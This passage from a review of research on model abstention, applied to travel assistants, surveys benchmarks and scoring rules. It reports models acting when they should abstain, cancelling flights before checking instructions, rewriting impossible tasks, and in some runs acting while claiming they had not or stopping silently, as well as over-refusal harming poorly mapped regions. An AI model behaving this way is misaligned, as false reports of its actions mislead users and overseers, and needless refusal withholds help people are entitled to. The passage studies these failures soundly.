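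*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured the share of questions models could answer in African languages while keeping their error rate no higher than in English. Adjusting the confidence scores separately for each language made them better calibrated but left that share unchanged. This is expected because the adjustment changes the scores without changing which answers rank highest.

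### Tests with impossible tasks

*GeoBenchX* (2025) is one of the few tests that check whether models decline map tasks. Of its 202 tasks, 98 are impossible with the data and tools provided. The tested model has 23 mapping functions, such as filtering a table or drawing a buffer around a feature, and a special tool for rejecting the task. A language model compares the tested model's steps with reference solutions.

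The models ranked differently on solving tasks than on rejecting impossible ones. In the first round, which tested seven models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet balanced the two best. GPT-4o mini and o3-mini were good at identifying impossible tasks but solved fewer easy ones. A later round added newer models, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy because it tended to offer some solution rather than reject the task. All of these models are now old, so the kinds of error they made are more useful than their rankings.

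Two of those errors would be equally harmful in a travel assistant. Some models used whatever area the data covered, despite being instructed to treat partial data as unavailable. Others changed the task into one they could solve. Similarly, a travel assistant might give directions to the Copper Pot when a traveller asked for the Copper Kettle.

Under the instructions, the models also could not ask the user questions and had to infer reasonable values for missing information. This makes the test easier to run, but it rules out asking for clarification, which is often the best response to an ambiguous name. The impossible tasks lack the data or tools needed to complete them, so they do not test whether a model rejects an invented place.

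*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 tool-using models in many settings on 263 pairs of tasks generated by an automated pipeline. The two tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes the second wrong to carry out. A model passes only if it completes the first task and abstains from the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Asking the user a question counts as a correct abstention.

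Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Across all models, scores averaged 80.6% on tasks they should complete and 59.1% on tasks they should not. Models that scored higher on the first group of tasks did not generally score higher on the second.

Some of the categories resemble failed lookups. Averaging the published scores over the 17 models gives 56% for tool failures, 51% for missing details, 39% for ambiguous requests and 28% for conflicting evidence, the hardest category. An agent that has to choose between two Victoria Parks, or between two gazetteers that disagree, probably faces one of the harder categories. Stronger models released since then may do better.

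How a model fails matters as well. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have abstained, the model took no harmful action but never told the user that it had stopped. In 19.7% it went ahead, and in 2.6% it acted but claimed it hadn't. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A travel agent should therefore resolve every place name before it books or cancels anything, because it may not be able to recover a cancelled seat.

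### The argument that tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this behaviour on tests that score only accuracy, which is the decision rule with k = 0. The threshold is then 0%, so even an unlikely guess is worth making. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever a search gives no confident answer, as happens with an unresolved place name.

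Tests of geography have the same problem. GeoHaluBench added a "Cannot Determine" option but scored it as an error. A comparison of 24 models at locating photographs, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, used a scale from 0 to 10, with 0 for no attempt. A photo-location test described by Epoch AI awards up to 5,000 points, with fewer points the farther the guess is from the correct location. This rewards near misses, but a guess on the wrong continent can't score below zero.

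As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question, an idea they developed in a version published in *Nature*. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a safeguard that made the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.

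| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

Subtracting one score from the other gives the error rate. GPT-5's error rate fell from about 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell by seven points, so a developer looking only at accuracy might have dropped the safeguard.

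Stating the penalty in the prompt made models abstain more, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question.

The most serious reply to the argument comes from Yona and colleagues, who conjecture that models may be unable to distinguish all their errors from their correct answers. Better scoring would then make models abstain more, but it would also suppress many correct answers. The negative scores are consistent with this, since those models were told the penalty and still guessed too often. The scores also fit the original argument, because a habit learned over long training may not disappear when one prompt changes the rules.

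Models seem to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. By the decision rule, this corresponds to a penalty for a wrong answer of 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. That penalty would be too high for recommending a café and far too low for directing an ambulance.

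Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use, where the model has to estimate the stakes. A travel application can help by setting a higher threshold for answering questions about trailheads and river crossings than about restaurants.

According to the review of failures from hallucination to homogenization, teaching a model to say "I don't know" may make it decline questions it could answer correctly, but training it only on correct answers forces it to guess.

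Yona and colleagues suggest giving uncertain answers with a warning, rather than stating them as fact or abstaining. If the system says "It may be on Mill Street, but I couldn't confirm that", the traveller still gets the guess and knows to check it. Suppose a hedged address earns 0.8 points if right and loses only 1 if wrong, because most people will phone first. At 70% confidence, its expected score is 0.56 − 0.3 = 0.26, compared with −0.5 for the same address given as fact with k = 4. The benefit disappears if the system attaches the same warning to every place, because users can't tell which ones are doubtful. It also depends on the café having a phone and on people reading the warning.

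### The cost of refusing where maps are poor

Strict rules against unmatched names do the most harm in places with the worst maps, because most unmatched names there are real. Travellers get fewer answers, and guesthouses and cafés missing from the map lose visitors.

Lowering the threshold for such regions would be a poor solution, because a wrong trailhead is just as dangerous in a badly mapped valley as in a well-mapped one, and probably more dangerous if help is further away. The penalty k should therefore stay the same.

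Before treating a name with no gazetteer match as invented, the system should look for other evidence, such as the business's own website or a local directory. If it finds none, it can keep a name that the user supplied, explain that the map of the area is incomplete and ask for a landmark. It should usually still leave out names that the model produced itself, since the traveller loses only a suggestion. The decision is harder in a region where almost nothing has a record, because the system must choose between a nearly empty list and a list of places it can't confirm. A list clearly marked as unconfirmed seems better than no list for restaurants, but the empty list is safer for mountain huts, where someone may be counting on a bed and shelter.
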